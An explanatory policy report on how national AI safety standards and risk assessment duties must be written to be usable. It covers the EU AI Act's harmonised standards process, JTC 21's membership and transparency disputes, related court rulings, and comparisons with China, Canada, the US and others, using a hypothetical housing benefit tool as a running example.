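# What national AI safety standards and risk assessment duties must specify to be usable

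## The terms and the rules in force

AI safety standards are rules for building, testing and using artificial intelligence so that it does not injure people or violate their rights. A risk assessment duty is a legal obligation to work out how an AI system could harm people, before anyone uses it and again when it changes. Governments in Europe, Asia and North America now impose both. The European Union's AI Act of 2024, the broadest of these laws, sorts AI systems by the danger they pose and applies most of its duties to those it classes as "high-risk".

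A standard is usable when a firm can tell from it what to do and an inspector can tell whether the firm did it. The European Commission, the EU's executive, similarly says that technical standards help companies "to understand what they need to do" and authorities "to know what they need to check". A standard can be usable without being good. For example, a rule that every firm must keep its system's logs for six months is usable, but on its own it protects almost nobody. A rule that "systems must be fair" is unusable, even if everyone agrees with it, because the firm has to guess what to do and the inspector has nothing to measure.

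A usable standard answers seven questions:

1. Whom does it bind? The company that built the system, the organisation that uses it, or both.
2. Which harms count? Physical injury is the traditional answer. AI rules often add discrimination and other violations of rights.
3. How much risk is acceptable?
4. What test shows that the system stays within that limit?
5. What record must the firm keep?
6. Who checks? It may be the firm's own staff, an outside body or a public authority.
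7. What follows a failure? Possible answers include a repair, a withdrawal from the market and a fine.

When a standard leaves a question open, the firm usually has to answer it. The draft European standard on AI risk management, for example, leaves the company whose product is under examination to decide how much risk is acceptable. According to iTeh Standards' *AI Risk Management*, a catalogue page that carries part of the May 2026 draft, providers must set objective criteria for acceptable risk, but the draft "does not specify acceptable risk levels".

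### The vocabulary, applied to a benefit tool

Suppose a software company sells a welfare agency a tool that reads applications for housing benefit and decides who receives it. The company is the *provider* because it developed the system and supplies it under its own name. The agency is the *deployer* because it uses the system in its own work. These meanings follow the Act's definitions, which the European Commission reproduces on its *Article 3* page. If the agency's own programmers build the tool and the agency uses it under its own name, the agency is both provider and deployer and has the duties of both.

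The tool's *intended purpose* is the use the provider states in its instructions, sales material and technical documents, including the conditions of that use. Here it is deciding housing benefit claims. If caseworkers start using the tool's scores to pick families for fraud investigations, that use is outside the intended purpose, but the provider may still have to account for it. Under the Act, a use outside the intended purpose is "reasonably foreseeable misuse" if ordinary human behaviour may well lead to it, and the draft risk management standard has providers look for such misuse when they identify risks.

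A *harm* is the damage done, such as an eligible family losing the benefit and then its flat. A *hazard* is a possible source of harm, such as training data with so few applicants on irregular wages that the tool misreads their payslips. The hazard can remain in the system for years without hurting anyone if no family with irregular wages applies.

*Risk* combines the probability of a harm with its severity. Suppose 10,000 eligible families apply each year and the tool wrongly refuses 200 of them. The probability of a wrongful refusal is 2%, and its severity ranges from a month's delay to eviction. If caseworkers review every refusal before the letter goes out and catch 150 of the 200 errors, 50 families, or 0.5%, are still wrongly refused. The risk that remains after protective measures is the *residual risk*. The agency could also reduce the severity without changing the probability, for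 instance by paying provisionally during an appeal.

The provider needs *risk acceptability criteria* to decide whether 0.5% is tolerable, because this arithmetic alone cannot show that. These criteria state the conditions under which a residual risk counts as acceptable, and the provider should write them down before it sees the result.

The European Commission's *AI Act* page uses an application for a public benefit scheme to illustrate why existing law falls short. When nobody can find out why a system reached a decision, it is hard to establish whether it treated the applicant unfairly. Access to essential public benefits is on the Act's list of high-risk uses, so the provider must put the tool through a *conformity assessment*, the procedure for showing that it meets the legal requirements, before supplying it. The agency, as a public body, must assess the tool's effect on fundamental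 rights before first use.

### Law, standard, guidance and code

People use "standard" loosely for texts with very different legal force.

A law binds everyone within its scope, and authorities and courts can enforce it. A technical standard is a specification that experts negotiate in a standards body. Following it is voluntary unless a law or a contract makes it compulsory. In Europe the main bodies are CEN and CENELEC, private associations whose members are national standards organisations and national electrotechnical committees.

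Official guidance is an authority's published reading of the law. The Commission has issued guidelines on which AI practices the Act prohibits and on what counts as an AI system. Guidance creates no new duty, but a firm that departs from it may have to defend that choice to an inspector who wrote the guidance or relies on it.

A voluntary code is a set of commitments that firms can choose to sign. The best-known AI example is the EU's Code of Practice for *general-purpose AI models*, which can perform many different tasks and which other companies build into their own systems. The code helps developers meet their legal duties, and developers that don't sign must meet those duties some other way.

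The differences have practical consequences in EU law. The Commission describes codes and standards as similar practical tools, but only certain standards can bring a *presumption of conformity*, which means that following the standard counts as meeting the law. *Harmonised Standards for the European AI Act*, from the Commission's science service, the Joint Research Centre, explains that a standard must contain requirements to support this presumption, and that guidance and recommendations alone are not enough. It also warns against requirements that are too abstract to apply.

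### From "appropriate accuracy" to a legal presumption

Since 1985, EU product law has set goals, called *essential requirements*, and left the technical detail to standards. The rules on accuracy for AI follow the same division.

High-risk systems must achieve "an appropriate level of accuracy" (European Commission, *Article 15*), and their providers must declare the accuracy level and metrics in the instructions for use. The article sets no percentage and names no metric. It could hardly do so, because the same requirement covers benefit tools, exam scoring and surgical robots.

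The Commission then asks the European standards bodies to supply the detail. It did this in May 2023, in a request covering ten subjects, including accuracy. A joint committee of CEN and CENELEC drafts the texts. A standard that results from such a request is a *harmonised standard*. Once a text is finished, the Commission compares it with the law and, if satisfied, cites it in the EU's Official Journal. The presumption applies only after this citation, even if the standard is already on sale.

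The European Commission describes the provider's advantage as a shift in the burden of proof. If the benefit tool complies with a cited accuracy standard, an authority that doubts the tool must show that it breaks the law. A provider may use its own method instead, but must then justify it from scratch. The presumption is rebuttable and limited in scope. Under *Article 40*, as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, it holds only "to the extent that those standards cover those requirements", so complying with an accuracy standard creates no presumption that the tool meets the cybersecurity requirements.

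An accuracy standard may not set a metric or threshold for the benefit tool. The Joint Research Centre doubts that standards can prescribe these for every high-risk system. It expects standards to cover how providers should choose a metric and a threshold, how to measure reliably, and what evidence to keep in support of the choice.

A provider that may choose its own metric can honestly declare a tool improved even when it turns away more people who qualify. Suppose two versions of the tool each assess the same 10,000 eligible families as before, plus 2,000 ineligible ones. The first wrongly refuses 200 eligible families and wrongly pays 300 ineligible ones, which makes 500 errors in 12,000 decisions and an accuracy of 95.8%. The second wrongly refuses 400 eligible families and wrongly pays 50 ineligible ones, which makes 450 errors and an accuracy of about 96.3%. The second version is more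 accurate, but it refuses twice as many eligible families.

*Article 15*, a compliance guide from the German research institute Fraunhofer FOKUS, treats whether the provider has documented accuracy, error rates and limits as a yes-or-no question, and whether the accuracy threshold suits the intended use as a matter of judgement in context. An inspector can check the documentation quickly. To make the threshold checkable too, a standard would have to state what a good justification contains, for example separate figures for wrongful refusals and wrongful payments, and a reason for the balance between them.

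No such standard has yet been cited in the Official Journal. According to the European Parliament's briefing *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, the Commission had cited one harmonised standard under the Act, and the rest were still in development. The Commission had not requested any standards for general-purpose models. A provider working on the benefit tool today must use its own judgement to decide what "appropriate level" means.

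### Standards for products and standards for organisations

EN 18286 is the only cited standard. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) describes it as a standard for the quality management system of organisations that provide AI systems. Such a system is the set of procedures by which a company runs its work, including those for approving design changes and handling complaints. The standard does not concern accuracy. Digital Policy Alert, a service that tracks regulation, dates its legal effect to 14 October 2026, after the Commission's decision appeared in the Official Journal.

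EN 18286 is thus a standard for how an organisation operates, whereas a product standard covers what the organisation makes. Even if an auditor confirms that the benefit tool's provider has a sound procedure for setting accuracy thresholds, the tool may still refuse too many families. A careless company, meanwhile, sometimes ships a tool that works. Good procedures make good products more likely and help inspectors trace what went wrong, which is why the Act requires them in addition to its requirements for the system, but they cannot replace those requirements.

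A second distinction, about whose risk is at stake, causes more confusion in practice. The Joint Research Centre notes that much of the existing international work on AI standards aims to protect the objectives of the organisation that uses AI. For the welfare agency, these would be its budget, its reputation and its exposure to lawsuits. The Act aims to protect the applicants. These aims can conflict, since a wrongful refusal that nobody appeals saves the agency money. The Commission says it ordered a new standard because of this kind of mismatch: the goals and definitions of ISO/IEC 42001, the established international standard for AI management systems, do not match the quality management system that the Act requires. A certificate under ISO/IEC 42001 may be worth having, but it brings no presumption of conformity with the Act.

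The draft risk management standard, prEN 18228, is based on product-safety principles. It covers only risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, and rules out its use for "managing risk faced by organizations". The catalogue lists its publication for 30 March 2027.

### The rules in December 2026

That date leaves about eight months before the duties for listed high-risk uses begin. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed those duties to 2 December 2027, partly because the standards were late. The duties for high-risk AI in products already covered by EU safety law, such as medical devices, begin on 2 August 2028. A longer grace period is relevant to the benefit tool. A high-risk system already in service when the duties begin is generally exempt until its design changes significantly, but if it is meant for public authorities,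 its provider and deployer must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless.

By contrast, the UK government has not introduced its promised law on the most powerful AI models, according to *AI safety*, a House of Commons Library briefing (Rough, 2026). The Crime and Policing Act 2026 gave the government powers to make AI safety regulations, but it had not used them by October. The AI Security Institute, a state body, tests new models before and after release.

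The table's EU and UK rows give the position in autumn 2026. The other nine rows give the rules and start dates as adopted by the end of 2025, so anyone relying on them should check for later amendments.

| Regime | Type of duty | Whom it binds | Date of application |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU: AI Act | Binding law: bans, requirements for high-risk systems, duties for general-purpose models | Providers and deployers | Bans from 2 February 2025, with an addition from 2 December 2026; general-purpose models from 2 August 2025; high-risk systems from 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 |
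| South Korea: AI Basic Act | Binding law: notices to users, risk management for "high-impact" AI | Companies that develop AI or offer services built on it | 22 January 2026 |
| China: measures on generative AI and on labelling | Binding rules: security assessment and filing for some services, labels on AI-made content | Providers of generative AI services to the public; online platforms for labelling | 15 August 2023; labelling from 1 September 2025 |
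| Japan: AI Promotion Act | Framework law: businesses are to cooperate with government policy, without fines | Businesses that develop or use AI | In full from 1 September 2025 |
| Vietnam: Law on AI | Binding law: risk classification, conformity assessment for high-risk systems | Developers, providers and deployers | 1 March 2026, later for systems already in use |
| Canada, federal: Directive on Automated Decision-Making | Binding internal policy: impact assessment before use | Federal departments | 1 April 2020 for new systems |
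| US, federal: White House budget office memorandum M-25-21 | Binding internal policy: testing and impact assessment for "high-impact" AI | Federal agencies | Minimum practices due by 3 April 2026 |
| California: SB 53 | Binding law: published safety framework, incident reports | Developers of frontier models, mainly the large ones | 1 January 2026 |
| New York: RAISE Act | Binding law: safety framework, incident reports | Large developers of frontier models | 1 January 2027, under amendments agreed at signing |
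| Colorado: SB 24-205 | Binding law: reasonable care against discrimination, impact assessments | Developers and deployers of high-risk systems | 30 June 2026, after a postponement in 2025 |
| UK | No general AI law; unused powers to regulate; state testing of models | No developer, under a dedicated AI safety law | None set |

*Frontier models* are the most capable general-purpose models of their time, and a *safety framework* is a developer's published rules for assessing and handling severe risks from them. Colorado is the first row to check, because its legislators had already moved the date once while still arguing about the substance.

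The rules for the welfare agency's benefit tool depend heavily on where the agency is located. A Canadian federal department must complete an impact assessment before it starts using the tool, and a US federal agency has a similar duty if the tool counts as high-impact. The California and New York laws would apply to the tool's provider only if it also trained frontier models. In Britain the agency would look to general equality and data protection law, where the term "AI system" may not appear.

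## Who writes the standard

A legislature, a ministry or agency, a committee of technical experts, or an ethics body can write a government's AI safety rules, and most governments use several of them in turn. For the housing benefit tool, each body left some of the hardest decisions to the next. Ethics advisers proposed principles for AI, the European Parliament and the member states' governments turned some of these into law, the Commission ordered technical standards, and a private committee is still drafting most of them.

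Legislatures are well suited to decisions that impose losses on some people to benefit others, such as which uses of AI to ban and who pays when a tool wrongly refuses a family, because voters can remove politicians who decide badly. But legislatures are slow. The EU's AI Act took more than three years to go from the Commission's proposal to entry into force, so a law is a poor place for anything engineers will need to change every year.

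A ministry or agency can change its rules faster than a legislature can, and it still answers to elected politicians. It is well suited to decisions that require experience of running or inspecting systems, such as what a report must contain and which precautions each level of danger requires. Canada's Treasury Board, a committee of federal ministers, issued the federal directive on automated decisions. Under it, a department answers a questionnaire about its planned system, and the score determines which of four impact levels applies, each with its own precautions. An agency can only do this well if it employs people who understand the systems, and AI companies compete to hire the same people.

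Standards committees are best at settling questions of measurement, such as how to draw a test sample or report an error rate so that two laboratories get the same result. Ethics bodies are good at noticing who could get hurt and which values conflict, but they usually have no power to bind anyone and seldom write tests.

### Value judgements and technical detail

The AI Act is the first law to use harmonised standards for fundamental rights. Earlier standards dealt with matters such as the flammability of toys. Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying in Brussels, objects to this new use in *Bias baked in* (2025). It argues that legislators and judges should decide how much bias a system may have and when a dataset represents the population well enough, not a private committee full of companies with a financial interest in the answers.

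The European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, accepts part of this argument. *Ombudswoman opens inquiry concerning the development of EU standards for artificial intelligence* states that the standards bodies will have to make both technical choices and "broader discretionary choices" about protecting rights. The European Commission replies that translating law into specifications requires people with strong technical skills and industry experience, and that companies are the main users of the specifications.

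Both sides are partly right. Suppose a rule lets the benefit tool refuse at most 1% of eligible families. Whoever sets that limit is deciding how many families may lose their rent money, and a software engineer has no special claim to make that decision. But nobody can apply the rule until someone has defined an eligible family, chosen the test cases and worked out how to identify wrongful refusals. People who have never handled benefit records will probably get these details wrong.

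The division is imperfect because the choice of measure also affects who gets hurt. In the earlier example, the version of the tool with the higher overall accuracy refused twice as many eligible families. A committee that adopts overall accuracy as its measure has made a decision about those families, even if its members think they are only doing statistics. It would be better for the committee to set out the possible measures and quantify the consequences of each, and for a public authority to choose the measure and the limit.

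The EU has not done this. The Act permits only "acceptable" residual risk, the Commission's order to the standards bodies adds no figure, and the draft risk management standard leaves the level to the provider. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation, warned that it expected neither the Act nor the standards to answer the legal and political questions that the requirements raise. On the evidence so far, the standards seem more likely to leave the central values to each provider alone than to confirm critics' fear that company experts will write their employers' values into them.

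### The European route, step by step

The process starts when the European Commission sends the standards bodies a request, which they may decline. The current request is the *Commission Implementing Decision of 23.6.2025 on a standardisation request* (2025), numbered C(2025)3871. It replaced the request of May 2023, which predated the final Act, and covers the same ten subjects, from risk management to conformity assessment. It set a deadline of 31 August 2025, ten weeks later, although the bodies had already reported significant delays.

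The decision's second annex lists what each standard must contain. The main points are:

- technical specifications with enough detail to ensure compliance and, where applicable, test methods and "objectively verifiable criteria";
- an annex, called Annex Z, that matches each clause to the legal requirement it covers and lists the relevant requirements that the standard leaves out;
- a clear separation between the clauses a firm needs for compliance and the rest;
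- terms that do not contradict the Act's definitions;
- as few chains as possible in which one standard refers to a second and the second to a third;
- proper consideration of the costs for small and medium-sized firms.

Both providers and inspectors could use a text like that. The annex sets weaker requirements for outcomes. For accuracy, it requires the standards bodies to make providers select, declare and reliably measure their metrics, but it requires metrics specific to certain systems only "where justified". It sets no limit on error or bias for any use.

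**Drafting.** The work then goes to Joint Technical Committee 21 (JTC 21), which CEN and CENELEC set up in June 2021. National standards bodies appoint its experts, who draft in five working groups. Kris Shrishak of the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, a long-time participant, told Corporate Europe Observatory that a draft often begins with an empty page and an open call for contributions. A company that already has an internal policy on the subject can submit it and so shape how everyone else approaches the draft.

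Seven Commission officials follow the committee as observers. They explain the law to the experts but do not draft or vote. In February 2025 about a dozen officials reviewed all the drafts. The European Commission reports that they found problems with the level of technical detail, the scope of the standards and how the standards fitted together.

**Enquiry and vote.** When a draft is ready, the national bodies open it to public comment. Any stakeholder in a member country can respond, including people outside its standards organisation, according to the *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025). The newsletter comes from the European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC), which leads the committee's work on broader participation. Normally the committee then revises the draft, and the national members formally vote on it.

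Commission staff review finished standards against a checklist agreed with CEN and CENELEC. Under the checklist, a standard should be clear enough to leave no room for arbitrary choices, and its tests should be reproducible. These two criteria nearly define a usable standard. The checklist also favours requirements on a product's design and properties over those on a company's competence or resources. EN 18286 fits this criterion poorly because it is a standard for organisations.

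Member states and the European Parliament can formally object to a standard after citation. The Commission then decides whether to keep the citation, restrict it or withdraw it. If the committee fails to produce an adequate text, the Commission can write its own "common specifications" under Article 41 of the Act. In February 2026 it told the Ombudsman that it had no plans to do so but was considering guidance to fill the gaps.

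### Late standards and postponed duties

By October 2025 the standards bodies had missed the new deadline as well. At a meeting on 14–16 October, the technical boards of CEN and CENELEC adopted what they called exceptional measures to have the main texts ready by the last quarter of 2026. A small group of experts already active in JTC 21 would finish the six most delayed drafts, then show them to the working groups for final comments. If the public enquiry on a draft was positive, the members would skip the formal vote. The committee would address any comments from the enquiry in the next version of the standard.

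Outsiders lose a good deal from the change because the enquiry is the only stage at which people who are not on the committee can propose changes. CEN and CENELEC stress that the enquiry stays open to everyone. But suppose a tenants' association points out that a draft accuracy standard takes no account of wrongful refusals. Under the shortcut, the committee could publish the draft unchanged and, after citation, providers could rely on it for years while the association waited for the second version.

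Despite the measures, the set is late, and by October 2026 only EN 18286 had legal effect. JTC 21's catalogue includes other documents because the committee also considers international standards for adoption. iTeh's *CEN/CLC/JTC 21*, a seller's listing, includes a document on bias in AI-aided decisions, but the Commission has not cited that document.

The high-risk duties were due to start on 2 August 2026 for listed uses such as public benefits. On 8 July, the EU adopted Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which postponed them by sixteen months, to December 2027. It also postponed the duties for AI in products under existing safety law by a year, to August 2028. In the recitals, the legislators attribute the postponement to the late standards and guidance and to the late appointment of national authorities. They reasoned that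 starting on time would have raised costs too much.

Even the new date may be tight. Kilian, Jäck and Ebel (2025) estimate in *Making digital regulation work* that firms need at least twelve months to implement the standards. Kilian has an interest in the subject, as the head of an AI testing company and a board member of the German AI association, but the estimate seems plausible for a company that must redesign its tests and collect new data. The risk management standard is due only eight months before the duties begin, and the Commission must still review and cite it after publication. The Commission's request also expires on 28 February 2027, a month before the standard is due, so the Commission will have to extend or replace the request if the schedule holds.

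When a law depends on private standards, delays in writing them can disrupt the legislature's timetable. The EU could set when providers had to comply, but it could not make a committee of volunteers and company employees finish the standards by then. It would have been safer to prepare common specifications or detailed guidance by a fixed date and let standards replace them as they were completed.

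### Who sits on the committee

CEN and CENELEC do not publish lists of JTC 21's members, so Corporate Europe Observatory searched LinkedIn and other online sources for people who said they took part, and found 143. Of these, 54 worked for corporations and 24 for consultancies, together 55% of the total. Another 23 came from universities and think tanks, and 13 from civil society. Microsoft and IBM each had four current employees among the 143. The Observatory also looked at the national bodies that send experts. *Big tech too influential over AI standards, warns report* (Kroet, 2025) gives the corporate share of their AI experts as 56% in France, 50% in the UK and 58% in the Netherlands.

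In January 2025 the Commission told Corporate Europe Observatory that industry was still the majority. But the Commission's later reply to the Ombudsman cites the committee's own questionnaire, launched in March 2025, in which civil society, public authorities, academics and "independents" made up more than half of the experts.

Both counts could be right if the consultants described themselves as independents in the questionnaire. Company employees would then be 54 of the 143 people in Corporate Europe Observatory's figures, or 38%. Neither count is complete, since one includes only people who advertise their membership and the other is based on a questionnaire. How consultants are classified matters because a consultant may be paid by a technology company without having to say so publicly. One anonymous expert described a meeting at which people from seven countries supported the same position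 and turned out to have the same line manager.

A headcount also doesn't show how long each participant can keep taking part. A multinational can join the national body in every country where it has a branch and pay staff to attend for years. The EU funds some of the other participants, with grants that average €1.37 million a year for the consumer organisation ANEC and €366,000 for the trade union confederation ETUC. Small Business Standards, which represents small firms, chairs the working group on risk and quality management. These groups have real influence, though ANEC's and ETUC's grants have to cover all their standards work, not only AI.

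#### The complaint to the Ombudsman

Corporate Europe Observatory complained to the Ombudsman in July 2025 (cited by the Commission as case 2025/1974/MIK). The group wanted the Commission to publish the experts' affiliations and the committee's minutes and working documents, to make consultants name their clients, and to improve the balance of interests. It proposed rules like those for the Commission's own expert groups.

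The European Commission answered that it could not publish information it did not have. The committee's online platform shows only which national body appointed each expert, and the code of conduct restricts participants from revealing who else attended or whom they work for. The Commission also rejected the expert-group rules, which require members to declare that they have no conflict of interest and would therefore exclude every company that provides AI systems.

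That is a good argument against banning conflicts of interest, but not against disclosing them. An engineer at Microsoft can draft just as well if her employer is disclosed. The Commission's main concern about disclosure was the business model of CEN and CENELEC, which earn money from standards. This might justify keeping drafts confidential, but it is hard to see how a list of participants and their employers would reduce sales.

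The Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, closed the case on 25 November 2026 with a finding of no maladministration, according to the European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026). She found that the Commission had taken concrete steps to hold the standards bodies accountable, reviewed the substance of standards before approving them, and was working to involve more of civil society. She also encouraged it to use the means it had to make the bodies' procedures more transparent, and made a series of suggestions. Two days later, the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) presented the outcome publicly as a request to the Commission. Her suggestions are not binding, so the committee's membership list stays private unless the Commission or the standards bodies decide otherwise.

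### What the courts have decided

Two judgments of the EU's Court of Justice shaped this dispute. The first, *James Elliott Construction* (2016), arose from cracks in a Dublin youth centre, which the builder blamed on crushed stone. The contract referred to a standard for such stone, and an Irish court asked whether EU judges could interpret that standard. The Court of Justice held that they could, because a harmonised standard forms part of EU law even though a private body writes it. The Court relied partly on the Commission's duty to monitor that body's work in detail and check the final draft.

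The European Commission accepts that it must do both, but maintains that it has no power to interfere in the technical content of a standard that follows the proper procedure and matches the law's essential requirements. This leaves a gap in accountability. If the committee chose a weak measure of accuracy for benefit tools that still fell within the words "appropriate level", the Commission could leave that choice to the committee as a technical matter, and no elected body would have made it. Parliament or a member state could object, but only on the ground that the standard failed to satisfy the law.

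The second judgment, *Public.Resource.Org* (2024), concerns access to standards, which standards bodies usually sell. Two non-profit organisations had asked the Commission for copies of four harmonised standards, most of them on toy safety, and the Commission had refused. The Court ruled that people have an overriding interest in reading standards that form part of EU law. By that reasoning, a family denied benefits by the tool, or its lawyer, can now ask the Commission for EN 18286. The ruling does not by itself put the standards online for free.

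The Commission holds that this right begins when a standard is cited, because an uncited standard has no legal effect. The Commission treats minutes and drafts as commercially sensitive material that it must normally withhold. In an April 2026 letter to the Commission's president, *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, the European Ombudsman notes that the Court took no position on agendas, minutes and lists of participants. Until a court rules on these, outsiders can count on reading a standard during the public enquiry and again once it has legal effect, but they cannot find out who argued for which clause.

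### Government-led drafting in China

China's main committee for AI safety standards is TC260, the national technical committee for cybersecurity standards. Companies and research institutes take part in its working groups, but it works under the direction of the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, which also enforces the rules that the committee's standards spell out in detail.

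This arrangement is fast. China's measures on generative AI took effect in August 2023, and TC260 published its *Basic Security Requirements for Generative AI Service* about six months later. The EU took almost three and a half years to go from the Commission's first request to its first cited standard. The Chinese document is also specific: a provider must test its service with at least 1,000 questions from a larger question bank, and at least 90% of the answers must be acceptable. The document was formally a technical reference, but providers had good reason to follow it because the regulator reviewed their services before public release. A national standard based on it took effect in November 2025.

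TC260 wrote down a pass mark, which the EU's committee has so far avoided doing. It could do this partly because the government had already settled the value judgements. The document's list of risks starts with content that violates "core socialist values", which includes political speech that most democracies protect. The standard is usable in the sense defined earlier, but a citizen who thinks the list forbids too much has no independent parliament or court to turn to. The EU's procedure is slower, but it gives critics a public enquiry, an ombudsman and a court.

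A democratic government could copy the direct link between regulator and committee without copying the values. It would have to publish the proposed limits for comment and let courts review them. It would also need a regulator with enough technical staff to lead the drafting, whereas the Commission has mostly observed it.

### From ethics principles to binding duties

Ethics bodies have influenced AI law despite having no formal power. In 2018 the European Group on Ethics in Science and New Technologies, which advises the European Commission, proposed nine principles for AI, including human dignity and justice. In 2019 a larger expert group appointed by the Commission set out seven requirements for "trustworthy AI". Legislators turned several of these into duties for high-risk systems in the AI Act, including human oversight, technical robustness and transparency, but left environmental well-being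 mostly to voluntary codes.

South Korea's experience was similar. In December 2020, the government published voluntary national ethics standards for AI, with three basic principles and ten requirements. Companies had no binding duties to notify users or manage risks until the AI Basic Act took effect more than five years later. The Act still leaves it to the government to publish ethics principles and to companies to adopt them, for example through their own ethics committees.

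China turned an ethics programme into a procedure in 2023, when ten government bodies issued trial measures for the ethics review of science and technology. A university or company whose AI research touches on sensitive ethical questions must set up a review committee with at least seven members, some of them from outside the organisation. The committee normally has 30 days to decide. Some projects, including highly autonomous decision systems that could endanger safety or health, also need a second review by outside experts. An inspector can check whether the committee exists, who its members are and when it met. The measures give much less detail on what makes a project acceptable, so two committees could follow them exactly and reach opposite decisions on the same system.

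To see what an ethics text lacks, take the principle "AI systems should treat people fairly" and apply it to the benefit tool. It does not tell the provider which people to compare, what to measure or how large a difference is unfair. A rule that an inspector could apply might read:

> Before first use, and after every change to the model, the provider shall run the tool on at least 5,000 past applications from eligible families, including at least 1,000 from families with irregular wages. The rate of wrongful refusals for families with irregular wages shall be no more than one percentage point higher than the rate for the other families. The provider shall keep the data and results for five years and show them to the inspector on request. The agency shall not use a tool that fails this test.

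Suppose the tool wrongly refuses 1.8% of families with regular wages (72 of 4,000) and 3.5% of families with irregular wages (35 of 1,000). The difference is 1.7 percentage points, so the tool fails and the agency cannot use it.

Setting the one-point allowance is a political decision. It lets the tool wrongly refuse up to 100 more families in every 10,000 because of how they earn their money, and a minister should have to defend that in public. The sample size is a technical matter, because with only 100 families in the smaller group, one wrong refusal would move the rate by a point and use up the allowance.

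The rule also has a loophole that an experienced tester would probably spot: the provider could pass by making the tool stricter with families on regular wages. If it wrongly refused 100 of those 4,000 families, their rate would rise to 2.5% and the difference would shrink to the permitted one point. No family would be better off, and 28 more would lose their benefit. The rule therefore needs a second limit, on the rate of wrongful refusals in each group. An ethics body might well have missed this without technical help, and a technical committee working alone would have had to invent the one-point allowance.

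### How standards are revised

Standards need revision because the technology changes and firms discover loopholes. CEN and CENELEC normally review a European standard within five years of publication, which is slow for AI. ChatGPT was released more than a year after they set up their AI committee, JTC 21, in June 2021.

Some AI standards will change sooner, because CEN and CENELEC have promised that JTC 21 will start on the next version of each accelerated standard immediately after publication, beginning with the comments it set aside. The committee will also get new work, since the legislators state in the 2026 regulation that they want the Commission to request further standards for companies that must follow both the AI Act and another product law, such as makers of medical devices.

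A revised standard gives a presumption of conformity only after the Commission has reviewed and cited it. The Commission usually sets a date after which the old version no longer gives that presumption. The benefit tool's provider should therefore record which edition it used and watch for that date.

A ministry can review the rules it writes on a shorter cycle. Canada's Treasury Board at first planned to review its directive on automated decisions every six months, then changed the interval to two years in 2023.

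## Which systems and organisations are covered

The benefit tool's provider has to find out whether the law applies to it before looking for a standard to follow. The four main ways legislators define a law's scope are a list of uses, a general test of impact, a threshold of training computation, and a threshold of company size. Many laws combine two or more of these.

### Four ways to draw the boundary

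A *list of uses* names the tasks that bring a system under the law, such as screening job applicants or deciding benefit claims. A firm can check the list before writing any code, and an inspector can compare it with the firm's sales brochure. But a list has arbitrary edges. The EU's entry on public benefits covers housing benefit but not tax remission, because remission is not a benefit or service as such, according to the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026). Yet a family could wrongly lose €3,000 through a faulty tool in either case. A list also misses uses that nobody thought of, and a narrow definition lets firms conclude that they fall outside it, as many employers have under New York City's law on hiring tools.

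A *general test of impact* covers any system that could seriously affect people's lives, safety or rights. It covers new uses without an amendment and leaves out harmless systems that happen to work in a sensitive field. However, a firm normally applies the test to its own product, and it saves money if it finds that the product isn't covered. An inspector who disagrees has to argue about what counts as a serious effect. A government can narrow that argument by turning the test into questions with fixed scores, as Canada has done for its federal departments.

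Neither method suits general-purpose models, because the same model can draft a poem or search a power station's software for flaws. For these, legislators set a threshold of *training computation*, the number of arithmetic operations used to train the model. More computation has usually produced a more capable model, and a developer can forecast the figure before training starts. But computation is only a proxy for danger. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, quotes Governor Gavin Newsom's objection, when he vetoed California's first frontier bill, S.B. 1047, in 2024, that smaller, specialised models might be as dangerous as the large ones the bill covered. Developers also keep finding ways to get the same abilities from less computation, so the models that fall below a fixed threshold become more capable every year.

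A *threshold of company size* spares small firms the cost of compliance, and an inspector can check it against the company's accounts. But revenue measures a firm's ability to pay for safety work, not the harm it could do. A laboratory that has raised billions from investors but has nothing to sell yet has almost no revenue. The EU mostly uses size to lighten duties rather than remove them. A 2026 regulation of the European Parliament and Council lets small and medium-sized firms, and some slightly larger ones, submit simplified technical documentation, but their systems must offer the same level of protection as those of other firms.

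### The EU's high-risk test

A system can be high-risk under the AI Act in two ways. The first covers products that already come under EU safety law, such as medical devices and lifts. The second covers systems whose provider intends them for a use listed in Annex III. The annex groups these uses into eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential public and private services, law enforcement, migration, and justice and democratic processes. Only the specific uses named under each area count. The Commission reviews the list every year and can amend it if certain conditions hold.

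Under essential services, the annex lists systems that public authorities use to evaluate whether people are eligible for public assistance, or to grant, reduce, revoke or reclaim it. The benefit tool is used for both, and either use alone would make it high-risk.

A system stays on the list even if the provider puts a caseworker at the end of the process. The European Commission takes the view that human involvement does not change what a system is for, so a tool that only recommends a decision is also covered. So is a tool that flags applications for possible fraud, even if an official investigates every flag, because the flag determines which families face delay or suspension.

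A disclaimer does little to keep a product out of the high-risk category, because the provider's sales material also counts towards the intended purpose. If the terms of service exclude benefit decisions but the sales video shows a welfare office using the product, the European Commission would treat it as high-risk. It takes the same view of a general assistant sold for every kind of office work, unless the provider consistently excludes the listed uses. The high-risk rules could therefore cover many products whose makers never considered their use in welfare claims.

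#### The Article 6(3) exemption

Some systems on the list do little more than clerical work. Article 6(3) lets the provider exempt a system that meets at least one of four conditions. In a benefits office, the following would probably qualify:

- a narrow procedural task, such as spotting incomplete forms or duplicate attachments;
- an improvement to finished human work, such as clearer wording for a decision letter that a caseworker has already drafted;
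- a search for patterns in past decisions, such as a quality check that compares completed eligibility assessments and leaves any correction to a human reviewer;
- a preparatory task, such as finding the legal provisions that a caseworker may need.

The exemption never applies to a system that does *profiling*, meaning the use of personal data to evaluate someone's characteristics, such as their health, behaviour or economic situation. The benefit tool would therefore not normally qualify, since it assesses a family's finances. A provider also cannot split the tool into a document reader, an income calculator and a flagging module and exempt each one, because the Commission treats them as a single system if their combined output influences the decision.

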